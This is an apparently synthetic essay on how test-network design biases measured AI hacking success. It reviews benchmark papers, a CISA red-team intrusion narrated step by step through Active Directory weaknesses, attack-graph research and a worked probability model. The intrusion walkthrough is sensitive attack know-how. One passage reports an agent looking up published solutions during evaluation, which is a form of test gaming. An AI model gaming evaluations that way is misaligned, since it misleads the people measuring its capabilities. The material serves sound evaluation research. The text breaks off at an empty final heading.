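# Planted attack paths and accumulated weaknesses: how the design of test networks affects measured AI hacking success

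## How test networks are built and how real weaknesses arise

AI developers, government institutes and university groups measure how well AI agents can hack by letting them attack networks built for that purpose. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps without human help. The testers give the agent a goal, such as reading a protected file on an inner server, and count how often it succeeds. They want to know how much this success rate reveals about the agent's ability to attack networks that weren't built to be attacked.

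### Flags, ranges and chains

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about work at the British government's institute for testing advanced AI, Ghanem (2025) said CTFs are appealing because a program can grade an attempt just by comparing two strings. He also listed their limitations. Most run only on Linux. They consist of a handful of containers (small isolated environments that share one machine), every container is visible to every other, and a quick scan shows the player all of them. Substantial red herrings are very unlikely.

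A cyber range is a larger environment, an isolated network of real or virtual machines used for attack practice or testing. Firewalls usually divide the network, so an attacker who controls one machine must use it to reach others. An attack chain is a sequence of such steps, each of which gives the attacker the access needed for the next. For example, a flaw in a public web server might let the attacker run commands on it. From that server, the attacker can reach an internal file store that is not accessible from the internet, where a file contains the password to a database.

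Many of the later cases involve Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network. Each managed unit is called a domain, and a group of domains is a forest. The same account often works on many machines, so an attacker who finds a password on one machine may be able to use it on others. Attackers usually aim for a domain administrator's account because it controls practically every machine in the domain. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on attack paths for cyber defence exercises, describes a realistic range with 11 servers, 30 Windows clients and five network appliances in four compartments, with Active Directory across them.

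The weaknesses in a working network are usually accumulated weaknesses, unplanned flaws left by ordinary operation. An administrator forgets to close a contractor's account, a firewall exception for one weekend's migration stays in place for years, or somebody uses the same password on two systems. No one has checked whether these flaws connect, and sometimes they do. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that when services pass permissions to one another, the combination can give an attacker rights that are visible only when the system is examined as a whole.

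Often, though, a find leads nowhere. Anything an attacker finds that might open a route is a lead; a live lead does open one and a dead end does not. Ghanem described attacking a corporate network as open-ended exploration in which even a series of working vulnerabilities might not get the attacker anywhere. Real systems may have no exploitable vulnerability at all, as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, note. (Penetration testing is authorised attack, done to find weaknesses before someone hostile does.)

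### Building backward from the goal

The designers of a test start with the objective, such as a record in an inner database. Next they choose the techniques they want the agent to demonstrate, perhaps exploiting a web application and then reusing a stolen password. For each technique, they place a weakness on a particular machine. Then they link the steps. For example, they put the database password in a configuration file on the web server, where anyone who has exploited the web application can read it. Finally, they run their own worked attack, called the reference solution, from beginning to end. If a firewall blocks a connection or a password does not match, they fix the fault and run it again. The result is a planted path, an attack chain deliberately built into the environment.

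Two recent systems automate much of this. In *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026), a language model proposes an exercise and ordinary software checks it. The plan must list, for each step, the file, credential or access it needs and the earlier step that supplies it. The software rejects any plan with a missing or circular link. Where the attacker has to pass through an intermediate machine, the software confirms that the connection works from that machine and fails from a sample of places where it should fail. A script then goes through the finished chain, but it tests only some kinds of step automatically. It leaves steps that depend on a real vulnerability to a human player or a separate attack program.

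In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and execute the complete attack. Their AI agents first attacked 239 vulnerable systems one at a time and recorded the access each flaw requires and the access it provides. Each network follows a template with three layers, one vulnerable machine in each layer, and a route from the outside to the final objective. Software fills the three slots from the entry inward and discards any combination in which one flaw does not provide the access the next one requires. An AI agent given the exploit instructions then attempts the whole route. The team built 1,840 networks from 23,789 proposals and kept the 1,148 on which this attack succeeded.

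### What a working reference solution leaves open

A successful reference solution proves that one attack works, but that attack may not exercise what the test is labeled as testing. The best-documented example comes from a designer who later checked for this mismatch.

*VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a compiler that turns records of known vulnerabilities into test scenarios, mostly single web applications. The compiler can also put a business workflow in front of the flaw, so that the agent must first get access headers, matching records and draft approvals right. Every scenario must pass four automatic checks: ordinary use works without leaking the protected marker, the reference exploit succeeds, specified near misses fail, and switching on a patch stops the exploit without disturbing ordinary use. All 1,597 scenarios in the original collection passed.

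After running the first evaluations, Wan read the code of 12 topics line by line. Each topic is one flaw in one software setting and yields many scenarios. Wan removed seven topics and narrowed the claims for the other five. Five of the seven did not contain the mechanism they were supposed to test. One was supposed to test an attack on Kerberos, the login protocol that Active Directory uses, but the program issued a random token and later looked it up in a table. Another was supposed to let the attacker gain full control of a Linux machine, but its program searched the request for certain text and returned a success message. The only command it ran was fixed and harmless. An agent that solved these topics would have received credit for skills it did not need to use.

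The other two topics were withdrawn for different reasons. One topic's patch blocked the reference exploit but apparently left another way to reach the same protected page. In the other topic, certain inputs could let the agent skip a precondition it was meant to satisfy, and the web protocol that the scenario was supposed to involve was missing. Wan found both gaps by reading the code and did not test them with live attacks. If the gaps can be exploited, they are small examples of unplanned routes, which are working attack chains that the designers did not intend.

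Seven out of 12 is a bad rate, but it should not be generalized to the whole collection, because the 12 were later additions with ambitious claims. All 76 core topics passed an automatic scan for the expected pieces of code. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fake Linux topic also contained a genuine command call of the kind such a scan looks for.

### Five properties that get lumped together

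People may call a test network artificial because of any of five properties: an attack route is guaranteed to exist, there is only one route, the designers placed clues, there is little irrelevant material, or each step fits the next. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and they do not all affect the score in the same direction.

Guaranteeing that every test network has a route to the final objective raises the completion rate, the share of runs that reach that objective, because networks that no attacker could complete are left out of the average. Validation can add a less obvious bias. Jiang and colleagues kept only the networks that their own AI agent could complete within an hour, which also excluded networks with routes that are possible but awkward for such agents. When they had a second model retry 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12.

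Having only one route, by contrast, can make an agent less likely to succeed. An agent that overlooks the one planted password has no other way forward, whereas an old and untidy network may offer one. Deng and colleagues describe a single attack path as typical of CTF design. However, designers can seldom be sure that only one path exists. Jiang and colleagues state that their proof of one working chain does not rule out others. An unplanned route can raise the completion rate while lowering the step score, which is the number or share of the designers' listed steps that a run completes, because an agent that takes a shortcut skips some of those steps.

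A small experiment that Wan ran on a separate set of scenarios shows how much a placed clue can matter. The agent had to get a background program to load a privileged module, which required knowing the module's name. When the name was listed nowhere, three models failed in all 18 runs, making 67 different wrong guesses between them. When Wan added the installed modules to a directory that the agents were already reading, they succeeded in all 18 runs, within four to six turns. The flaw and the defences were identical in both conditions. Although this is a single scenario, it shows that a route can exist and pass every check even when the attacker has no practical way to discover it.

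In a related but much larger experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied what they told the agent at the start. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed 15.4% of the attacks when given only the entry address and the objective. Adding a map of the network raised that to 20.1%. When the instructions also named the target services, their known vulnerabilities and the necessary credentials, it completed 55.7%. These last instructions combined several kinds of help, and the model may have seen these public vulnerabilities in training. Still, much of the difficulty evidently lay in knowing where to attack.

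A test is also easier when the network contains few irrelevant machines. The same team surrounded each attack chain with different amounts of ordinary business equipment, from about seven visible machines in all to about 50. With more machines, the success rates of four models fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. Kimi-K3 started at 60.8% and lost about a sixth of its successes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna started at 29.0% and lost a third. These agents already had the list of targets, so the extra machines mainly took up their time. An agent without the list would have to investigate the extra machines, and its success rate could well fall further.

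The fit between steps is the least visible of the five, and probably the most artificial. Jiang and colleagues tried filling their three slots at random from the library of working vulnerabilities. Of the resulting networks, 88.5% started up correctly, but a complete attack succeeded on only 4.0%. Matching each flaw's output to the next one's requirements raised the figure to 43.5%, and also checking practical conditions, such as whether an exploit's return connection could get through, raised it to 60.0%. These results show that individually exploitable flaws often don't combine into a complete attack. But the 4.0% is not an estimate for real networks, where an attacker may find dozens of leads in each layer instead of one.

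He and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability. Four of the five properties support that conclusion, but the single route does not, and neither does a clue so obscure that no agent finds it. Whether tests on a particular network overestimate or underestimate capability therefore depends on how its designers combined these properties.

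### Why designers build tests this way

These design choices are deliberate. A working company network changes from week to week as people patch machines and open accounts, so two models tested a month apart would face different targets. A designed network starts from the same state every time, and testers can change one thing while keeping the rest the same. Jiang and colleagues could measure the effect of background machines described above only because they could build each chain four times in different surroundings. The AI Security Institute's open-source toolkit, *Inspect Cyber*, exists largely for this purpose. Two configuration files define a test, and researchers can produce variants with different instructions or tools. Commercial penetration tests don't provide material for such comparisons, because their reports are confidential and concern proprietary systems.

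Designers also want to know how hard a test is. Public CTFs provide a free baseline from the results of hundreds of human players, but Ghanem warned that players also publish their solutions. His team therefore commissioned its own challenges and had people attempt them.

Planned steps also make partial credit possible. Kimi-K3 reached the first of the three objectives in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the last in 55.7%. A pass-or-fail score would not show where the unsuccessful runs stopped. Partial credit matters more on longer paths, such as the one in The Last Ones, a corporate network with a single planned attack of 32 steps.

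Ghanem suspected that good ranges are rare partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real systems. Automation eases this shortage. Jiang and colleagues needed 16.2 minutes on average to set up a candidate network and run its first validation. Safety is also a reason to isolate test networks, since an agent running in a live company's network could interrupt its work or read its customers' data. Jiang and colleagues' ranges contain only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and no real credentials.

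The strongest reason to plant an attack path is that it helps testers interpret failure. If an agent gets nowhere on a network with no known route, the testers cannot tell whether the agent is weak or the network is secure. A reference solution shows that the network can be breached, which is why the AI Security Institute includes checking that a task can be solved among the good practices its toolkit promotes. Testers who don't plant a path, whether they use real software or a hardened network, lose that certainty but get a target that nobody arranged for the attacker.

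## A real network: what a government red team found

A red team attacks an organisation with its permission, imitating a hostile intruder. A red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent about three months attacking an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation that had requested the assessment. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) is useful here because it covers several failed attempts as well as the route that worked.

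### The intrusion in order

The team began with no inside knowledge of the organisation's technology. It worked out employees' email addresses from public sources and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but neither gave the team access. The organisation's workstations had two security products, and the team had known about only one. The other stopped the files and raised an alert, which the defenders never read.

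Next the team searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found an old web service with a publicly known flaw. The same server had a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who finds it run commands on the machine remotely. Somebody else had left it there, and the team used it to get in.

CISA's summary attributes this web shell to a third party's earlier security assessment, while the main text attributes it to a vulnerability disclosure programme, in which an organisation lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. Both can be true, since a participant in such a programme is a third party testing security. But the defenders hadn't known the shell was there, and CISA writes only that they "believed it was likely leftover" from the programme. CISA also writes that the team used a public exploit for the old service to install a web shell, so deleting the leftover one would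 probably not have kept the team out.

The account that ran the web server had more rights than it needed, which let the team take full control of the machine. The server was connected to a shared file store that held the home directories of hundreds of Linux users. By default, such a store treats the administrator of a connected machine as an ordinary user, but the organisation had switched this protection off, so the team could read everyone's files from the web server. They found 61 private keys for logging in to other machines, a file containing a working domain password, and a certificate that a computer could use to prove its identity.

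Two of the accounts whose keys the team had found had full control of hundreds of Linux servers. Within a week of getting in, the team had moved to several servers and set up lasting access on four. It also used what it had found to take over a management server, where another key let it into six sensitive business systems.

In the Windows network, the team listed the accounts and computers in Active Directory and found 42 machines with a setting called unconstrained delegation. A machine with this setting stores a reusable login ticket for every user who authenticates to it. The certificate file appeared from its name to belong to one of these machines, and the team used it to take over that machine. The team then made a domain controller (a server that runs the domain) authenticate to the machine and captured the controller's ticket. About two weeks after first getting in, the team had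 the domain administrators' credentials and could reach nearly every Windows machine.

Other attempts failed. The team tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people, and cracked none. It also took over administrators' workstations, hoping that someone would connect one to a more sensitive network. It kept this access for several weeks before losing it, but never received a signal from such a network.

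The team's contacts inside the organisation also gave it four network ranges to target. The team reached three but found no path to the fourth, which contained the operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. It did reach a dashboard for that equipment through the operators' workstations, but it had little time left and found no way to compromise the equipment itself.

CISA helped the defenders by reporting the web shell and the flaw to the organisation, which a real intruder would not have done. The defenders took the affected site off the public internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they cut off most of the red team's access, leaving it with only four machines. They discovered the break-in on the management server because somebody was using its key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. In the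 Windows network, they missed the steps that gave the team control of the domain.

Eventually the team and its contacts agreed that the defenders would watch and report but stop blocking. Anything the team reached after that shows that a route existed, but not that the team could have completed it against active defenders.

### How the weaknesses got there

CISA explains the origin of only some of these weaknesses. The last column of the table is inference and gives an ordinary event that could have caused each weakness or kept it in place.

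| Weakness | What CISA states | Possible ordinary event (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated web software | The security team warned management, which accepted the risk. The security team later added a web firewall but left it in monitoring mode. | Someone wanted to check that the firewall would not break the site, and never switched it to blocking. |
| Leftover web shell | Defenders thought it came from the disclosure programme. | The tester did not clean up, and nobody inspected the server afterwards. |
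| Web server account with too many rights | The rights were excessive and loosely written. | An administrator needed a maintenance job to run and granted more than it required. |
| Unprotected file store | The organisation changed a safe default to support a few legacy systems. | Nobody reviewed the exception once it worked. |
| Unprotected keys and certificate | The organisation did not require passwords on login keys, and the certificate had none. | Staff wanted scripts to log in unattended, and someone saved the certificate while setting up a server. |
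| Poor separation between networks | Firewalls did not adequately divide the outer network from the inner one. | An administrator opened connections for one application and never narrowed them. |
| Unconstrained delegation | Machines had the setting unnecessarily. | An application once needed it, and administrators copied the configuration. |

Research on another real organisation makes such guesses plausible. For *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon worked with the administrators of a network with several hundred thousand users and machines. They found that people who moved to a different set of servers sometimes kept their rights on the old ones. They also describe an administrator who gives a large group rights on a demonstration machine, because he doesn't yet know who will present the new technology, and then forgets to remove those rights. Other administrators used powerful accounts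 to log in to ordinary machines, or ran scripts that did so on every machine.

Dunagan and colleagues call such choices "locally reasonable decisions" and argue that large organisations lack the tools to see their combined effect. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes the same process as a drift away from good practice. Ngo adds that people with overlapping jobs often get one account with the rights for both.

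In a designed network, the database password is on the web server because the designer put it there for the next step of the attack. The person who loosened the security settings on this organisation's file store was thinking about legacy systems, and the person who saved the certificate there was presumably thinking about one Windows server. Neither had any reason to consider the web shell. Their decisions formed an attack path because many people kept things in the same file store.

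The route branched at the file store rather than forming a single chain. The store provided separate ways into the Linux servers and the Windows domain, so removing the certificate would still have left the 61 keys, while securing the store would have blocked both ways in. The network also had weaknesses that the reported route did not need. For example, the organisation appeared to keep readable passwords in the description fields of Active Directory accounts, where every domain user could see them.

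### Why many connections can give few routes

An attack graph is a diagram of such connections. In the version Dunagan and colleagues used, each node is a machine, an account or a security group. An arrow from one node to another, called an edge, means that whoever controls the first can control the second. A machine has an edge to every account that logs in to it, and an account has an edge to every group it belongs to. Accounts and groups have edges to the machines they administer. Programs such as BloodHound now draw similar graphs for Active Directory, with many more kinds of permission.

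An attack path is an unbroken series of edges. Suppose an attacker takes over a receptionist's computer and so gets the receptionist's account. The account belongs to a group that administers a print server, and a domain administrator is logged in to that server. Four edges then lead from the receptionist's computer to control of the domain.

Edges work in only one direction, so a network can have many of them and no complete route. For example, a company might have 1,000 workstations, one for each employee, and ten administrators with rights on all of them. Those rights make 10,000 edges, all running from the administrators to the workstations. An intruder on a workstation gets one employee's account and can go no further.

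Now one administrator logs in to a workstation to repair it. This adds an edge in the other direction, but it helps only an intruder who is already on that workstation. If somebody has also given all employees administrative rights on that machine, the two small decisions together expose the whole company, because an intruder on any of the 1,000 workstations has a route, and every route passes through that machine.

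Microsoft's recommended design aims to prevent this. As Ngo explains, it sorts accounts and machines into tiers by privilege and allows higher tiers to control lower ones, but not the reverse. An intruder who starts in a low tier can therefore move up only where the network breaks this rule.

In a real directory, very few users may have an attack path to the domain administrators' group. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) examined a university's Active Directory with about 100,000 nodes and 1.2 million edges. Only about 0.02% of regular users had such a path, or about six people at a university with roughly 30,000 users. Some nodes lay on more than 80% of the shortest paths. An attacker who started from a randomly chosen account would have found plenty of permissions to investigate, but almost certainly no chain of them that led to the administrators' group.

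Other networks are far more open. The organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges in 2007. In a random sample of 1,000 machines that people had recently logged in to, 981 gave an attacker a way to reach more than 1,000 others. Spreading to many machines is a different goal from reaching the domain administrators, so this result does not contradict the university's. But Ngo also cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most privileged tier, so the university's network does not represent company networks in general.

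Even in the more open network, a few decisions accounted for much of the exposure. Dunagan and colleagues calculated that the first 78 configuration changes they approved would reduce the 981 machines to 453. Some of these changes, such as revoking a huge group's rights on a machine, removed many edges at once. The number of edges is therefore a poor guide to the number of complete routes, which depends on whether a few exceptions connect the ordinary accounts to the powerful ones.

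Much of the research on this structure uses synthetic graphs, because organisations treat maps of their own attack paths as sensitive. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the typical graph as a tree that follows the organisation chart, with extra edges for security exceptions. They based this description on synthetic graphs. In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) expect the paths attackers use to be short, but call this an "unproven observation".

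Nguyen and colleagues point out that common generators assign permissions at random, which real administrators do not do. On one such graph, a defender had to remove about 600 links to break all the shortest paths to the domain administrators. On a graph that Nguyen's team built to follow real administrative practice, removing 29 was enough, and the university's own graph gave a similar result. A test designer who assigns permissions at random may therefore create many more paths than a well-run directory of the same size has.

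The available attack routes also change over time, so one that fails at midnight may work at ten in the morning. Ngo mapped 102 days of real login records from one organisation, with 270 users and 338 computers, onto a synthetic graph. New connections between users and machines kept appearing throughout the period. In his simulations, attackers generally did better when more people were logged in, because each login can expose an account on another machine.

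A path on a graph may not work as an attack, because a firewall can block a step the graph allows, as Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge. Their graph can also omit routes, since it contains only logins, group memberships and administrative rights. In CISA's case, it would have left out the web shell and the file store, which the team used to get from the internet to the Windows domain.

### What published intrusions leave out

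In the notice announcing its advisory, CISA (2024) highlighted the team's attack path to the domain controller and the equipment dashboard. This is useful to defenders, who want to know what to fix, but it gives a selective record of the search. CISA lists the blocked phishing files and the 115 uncracked passwords among the organisation's strengths, so these failed attempts appear partly because they show a defence working. Defenders learn little from a key to a machine that no longer exists, so there is no reason to report one. CISA gives the number of keys the team collected but not how many were useless.

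When a team fails to reach a target, the reason can also be unclear. CISA's red team attacked another large infrastructure organisation in 2022. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (CISA, 2023) reports that extra login checks kept the team out of one sensitive business system. The team had a workable plan for a second system but ran out of time. If CISA had reported only that the team reached neither system, readers could not have known which attempt was blocked and which was unfinished. Likewise, the fact that the team found no path to the operational technology in the later assessment does not prove that there was none.

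The published assessments are probably a selected sample too. Both organisations had asked CISA to attack them, and an assessment in which the team never got in would give CISA much less to write about in an advisory. The two published cases show how accidental weaknesses connect, but they can't be used to estimate a completion rate for real networks.

Test networks modeled on such reports inherit these gaps. A designer could rebuild this intrusion with an old web server, a carelessly managed file store, a certificate and a badly configured Windows machine. Every step would come from the real intrusion, but the result would still be a planted path with most of the dead ends missing. To reproduce the original difficulty, the designer would need to know how many other services the team examined before it found the old one and how many files it searched before it noticed the certificate, neither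 of which CISA reports.

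## A worked calculation: the same agent on three small networks

Some arithmetic shows how much dead ends can lower an agent's success rate and how much alternative routes can raise it. Suppose the same agent attacks three networks. It completes each step with probability 0.95, and every route to the objective takes eight steps. The networks differ only in how many leads they contain and how many of those actually reach the objective. The numbers are invented for illustration.

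### One planted path, two live leads, ten live leads

Network A is a test range with one planted attack path and no other weaknesses. The agent must complete all eight steps, so its chance of success is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

Network B is an untidy company network with 40 leads, two of which are live. Each live lead opens its own eight-step route, as difficult as the one in Network A. The agent has time to try ten leads and picks them at random.

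For the agent to miss both live leads, the first must be among the 30 leads it doesn't try and the second among the other 29:

- No live lead tried: 30/40 × 29/39 = 0.558
- One live lead tried: 2 × 10/40 × 30/39 = 0.385
- Both live leads tried: 10/40 × 9/39 = 0.058

The number of live leads the agent tries follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. If the agent tries one live lead, it succeeds with probability 0.663, as on Network A. If it tries both, it fails only when both routes fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.337² = 0.887. Its overall chance of success is 0.385 × 0.663 + 0.058 × 0.887 = 0.31.

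Network C also has 40 leads, but ten are live. The same method gives these figures:

| Live leads tried | Chance on Network B | Chance on Network C | Success in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.558 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.169 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.311 | 0.887 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0.485 | 0.973 on average |
| **Overall success** | **0.31** | **0.86** | |

A tester who knew only the 66% success rate from Network A would predict more than twice the actual rate on Network B and underestimate the rate on Network C. The agent succeeds 61% of the time when five of the 40 leads are live and 68% of the time when six are, so its success rate passes Network A's at about six live leads.

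The same improvement in skill could also raise a model's score a lot on a planted path but much less on a network like B. An agent that never failed a step would score 100% on Network A but only 44% on Network B, because in the other 56% of attempts it would never try a live lead.

The results of one experiment loosely resemble the difference between A and C. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested an older version of PentestGPT, an AI penetration-testing system, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 choosing the commands and a person running them. It broke into Metasploitable 2, a practice machine with several independent flaws and no single intended route, in all five runs. It failed in all three runs on two machines with a definite attack chain. But Metasploitable 2 is the simplest of these targets and has well-known published solutions, so the number of routes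 may not explain the difference.

### The chance that a route exists

Tests with a planted path leave out networks that have no route, but a forecast for real networks has to include them:

chance of success = chance that a route exists × chance of success if one exists

Suppose that out of 100 companies, 40 have no route, 40 have networks like B and 20 have networks like C. The agent would break into about 12 of the B networks and 17 of the C networks, for a total of 29 companies. A tester who applied the result from Network A would predict 66. Multiplying by the 60% of companies that have a route lowers the prediction to 40, which is still too high because most of the remaining networks are harder to search than Network A. The tester also needs to correct for how hard the routes are to find.

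Nobody has a good general estimate of the first factor. It depends on where the attacker starts, and the share of users with a path to the most privileged accounts varies widely in the Active Directory figures given earlier.

### When an agent should give up

Knowing that a network can be breached should also change how long an agent keeps trying. The table compares Network B, where the agent knows that two leads are live, with a network that is equally likely to be like B or to contain only dead ends. It shows how the agent's prospects change as it tries more leads without success.

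| Leads tried without success | Next lead succeeds, route guaranteed | Chance that a route exists, no guarantee | Next lead succeeds, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 50% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 31% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 6.5% | 20% | 1.3% |

If the network is guaranteed to be solvable, each failure makes the next lead more promising, because the live leads must be among the fewer that remain. Without that guarantee, each failure is also evidence that there is nothing to find, and in this example that effect outweighs the first. An agent that knows its test is solvable should therefore usually continue until its budget runs out, while a real attacker who could move on to another company has good reason to stop earlier.

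This makes it hard to interpret findings that agents give up too soon. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 runs in which agents failed to gain full control of practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. It found that Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, gave up too soon in 30% of its failures, and that the paper's own system, also called MazeRunner, did so in 23.5%. All these machines had a solution, but some of the same decisions to stop could have been sensible on a network that might have none.

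Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2, an agent designed to drop a line of attack when repeated failures suggest that it is too difficult. In one of their examples, solving a machine called PlayerTwo required attacking an undocumented game protocol. The agent found the protocol, attacked it three times without success and then gave up on it. Deng and colleagues write that the rule worked as designed. Giving up was a mistake only because the machine was solvable.

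### Steps that do not fail independently

Multiplying 0.95 by itself assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to AI agents in general. If a longer task has more steps and each could end the attempt, the success rate falls exponentially with length. In this model, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

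This only roughly fit the data Ord was explaining, which came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

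*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success against task length cannot establish this. Suppose the risk is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. Agents fail most of the difficult tasks at short lengths, so a growing share of their successes at longer lengths comes from easy tasks, and the risk appears to fall. Comparisons of repeated runs of the same task gave no evidence of a falling risk. Under several assumptions that Zhao could not verify, the data for five leading models suggested that the risk rises.

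The order of the risks doesn't affect the results on the three networks, because only the product of the eight probabilities counts. Variation between routes has a small effect. If half the routes had steps with a 99% chance of success and half had steps with a 91% chance, the average success rate on a route would be 70% instead of 66%. In the extreme case, where all eight steps succeed or fail together, the rate would be 95%. Even that would raise overall success on Network B only from 31% to 42%, because the agent still has to find a live lead.

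Retries could have a larger effect on Network A. An agent that could retry each failed step once, with an independent 95% chance of success, would complete the route 98% of the time, but real retries are unlikely to be that independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These runs were not network attacks, but they suggest that an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

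### Leads that are not chosen at random

A competent attacker tries the most promising leads first. If the agent always included both of Network B's live leads in its ten attempts, it would succeed 89% of the time. If it never tried either because both looked unpromising, it would always fail. Random search gives a result between these extremes, and the right correction depends on how promising the live leads look.

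Li and colleagues found that models tend to choose the most common kind of attack. On a Windows machine called Garfield, MazeRunner focused on well-known attacks that needed no preparation, including guessing administrator passwords, and missed an unusual route through account permissions. Assuming random search would therefore underestimate such an agent's success on a network with reused passwords and overestimate it where the only way in is an unusual local exception. A test designer who plants a textbook weakness or leaves an obvious clue also makes the agent's search better than random.

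### Routes that meet at the same obstacle

The calculation for Network C treats the agent's chance of success on each route as independent of the others, but real routes often share machines, such as the file store in the CISA intrusion.

Suppose the ten live leads in Network C have separate first halves but share their last four steps, and an agent that fails those steps once will fail them on every attempt. Its chance of completing the shared half is 0.95⁴ = 0.81. Its chance of completing at least one of the separate halves is 0.92, so its overall success is 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.75, down from 0.86. If the routes share all eight steps, the extra live leads make the route easier to find but give the agent no second chance at completing it, and success falls to 0.64, slightly below Network A.

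A difficult bottleneck has a much greater effect. If all routes passed through a machine that the agent could defeat on 30% of networks, it could succeed at most 30% of the time, however many leads were live. Sharing steps matters less on Network B because the agent seldom tries both live leads. Even if the routes share all eight steps, the agent's success rate falls only from 31% to 29%.

The agent's own habits can also create the bottleneck. *AEGIS* tested two AI hacking tools, Cochise and OpenHands, three times each on its 46-machine exercise network, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. Cochise failed to get its first foothold in all three runs. OpenHands got a foothold every time but never moved on to another machine. If each tool's failures had been independent from run to run, they would probably have occurred at more varied stages of the attack.

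OpenHands had two working exploits, but its connections to the compromised machine broke eight times, and each time it ran the exploit again instead of setting up a more stable connection. A third exploit would probably not have helped. Three runs per tool are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a reason to distrust the 86% for Network C.

### What a dead end costs

The calculation also assumes that every lead takes the same effort, which is doubtful. Lovelace and colleagues ran a newer version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 three times on one practice machine under the same settings. It succeeded each time from the same foothold, but the runs cost between $1.84 and $10.28. *Honeyval* (2026) tested honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to occupy attackers. Decoys run by language models received about 2.6 times as many requests from hacking agents as simple ones did, so a convincing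 dead end can waste much more effort than an obvious one.

If each lead took two and a half times as much effort as assumed, the agent could try only four leads instead of ten. Success on Network B would fall from 31% to 13%, and on Network C from 86% to 52%. Network A has no dead ends, so its result would stay at 66%. The result on the planted path would then overestimate the agent's success on Network C instead of underestimating it.

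Whether agents really waste this much effort depends on how well they backtrack, or return to an earlier point and try something else after a failure. *AEGIS* lists difficulty backtracking after failed exploits as a recurring problem, but cites earlier research for this, including the original *PentestGPT* (2023). That paper tested models such as GPT-4 when they could process only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once. The models often neglected their earlier discoveries and got stuck.

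In the AEGIS team's runs, both tools kept track of what they had found, and the team suggests that the earlier limitations may no longer apply. The problem was poor judgement, as when Cochise concentrated on minor flaws in a web server instead of investigating other machines, and rejected exploits based on version numbers without trying them. The paper therefore supports the idea that dead ends waste a lot of effort, but not the older explanation that agents forget what they have learned.

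Deng and colleagues measured the problem more directly by comparing the original PentestGPT with their new version on 13 practice machines. The original went 12.4 steps down a line of attack on average before changing direction, while the new version went 5.1. The original backtracked in 8% of cases and the new version in 34%. On one machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and failed to detect that it could bypass the login. Since the original took about two and a half times as many steps before changing direction, a budget of four leads is a plausible guess for it if ten is right for the new version.

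The newer system's figures may be too favourable, however. Li and colleagues found that its underlying agent searched the internet for published solutions, and an agent that finds the answer has less need to explore. When they banned these searches and discarded any progress made after a violation, they found planning errors in 68% of PentestGPT v2's failed runs. Li's team was promoting a rival system, but its objection is specific, and it checked its own test records for the same problem.

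Results with newer models are mixed. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three failed runs of the older setup, and in all three the agent kept varying a method that wasn't working. The newer setup with Opus 4.8 solved all three targets in every run that counted. In one run it tested a way to gain full control, found that it didn't work, and succeeded with a password it had recovered. Both the model and the software changed, so it is unclear from this comparison which one improved the backtracking.

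The same team then tried Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a Hack The Box machine with a longer attack chain. All three runs used up a budget of 60 decisions without getting a foothold, and two had no exploit attempt in their final records. The agent never repeated a task exactly, but it kept finding new things to check about the same two services. This failure was nearly the opposite of the older setup's, though both used up the budget.

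Dead ends probably hurt older systems more than the calculation assumes, so 31% is probably too high for Network B. Evidence from only a few runs suggests that current agents recover from dead ends with little effort on short attacks but still waste effort on longer ones. The design of *Shell or Nothing* (2025) could measure the effect of dead ends more directly. It places one vulnerable service on a machine with zero, one, three, five or seven harmless ones, so testers can add dead ends without changing the number of vulnerable services.

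## A corporate network with one 32-step planned attack

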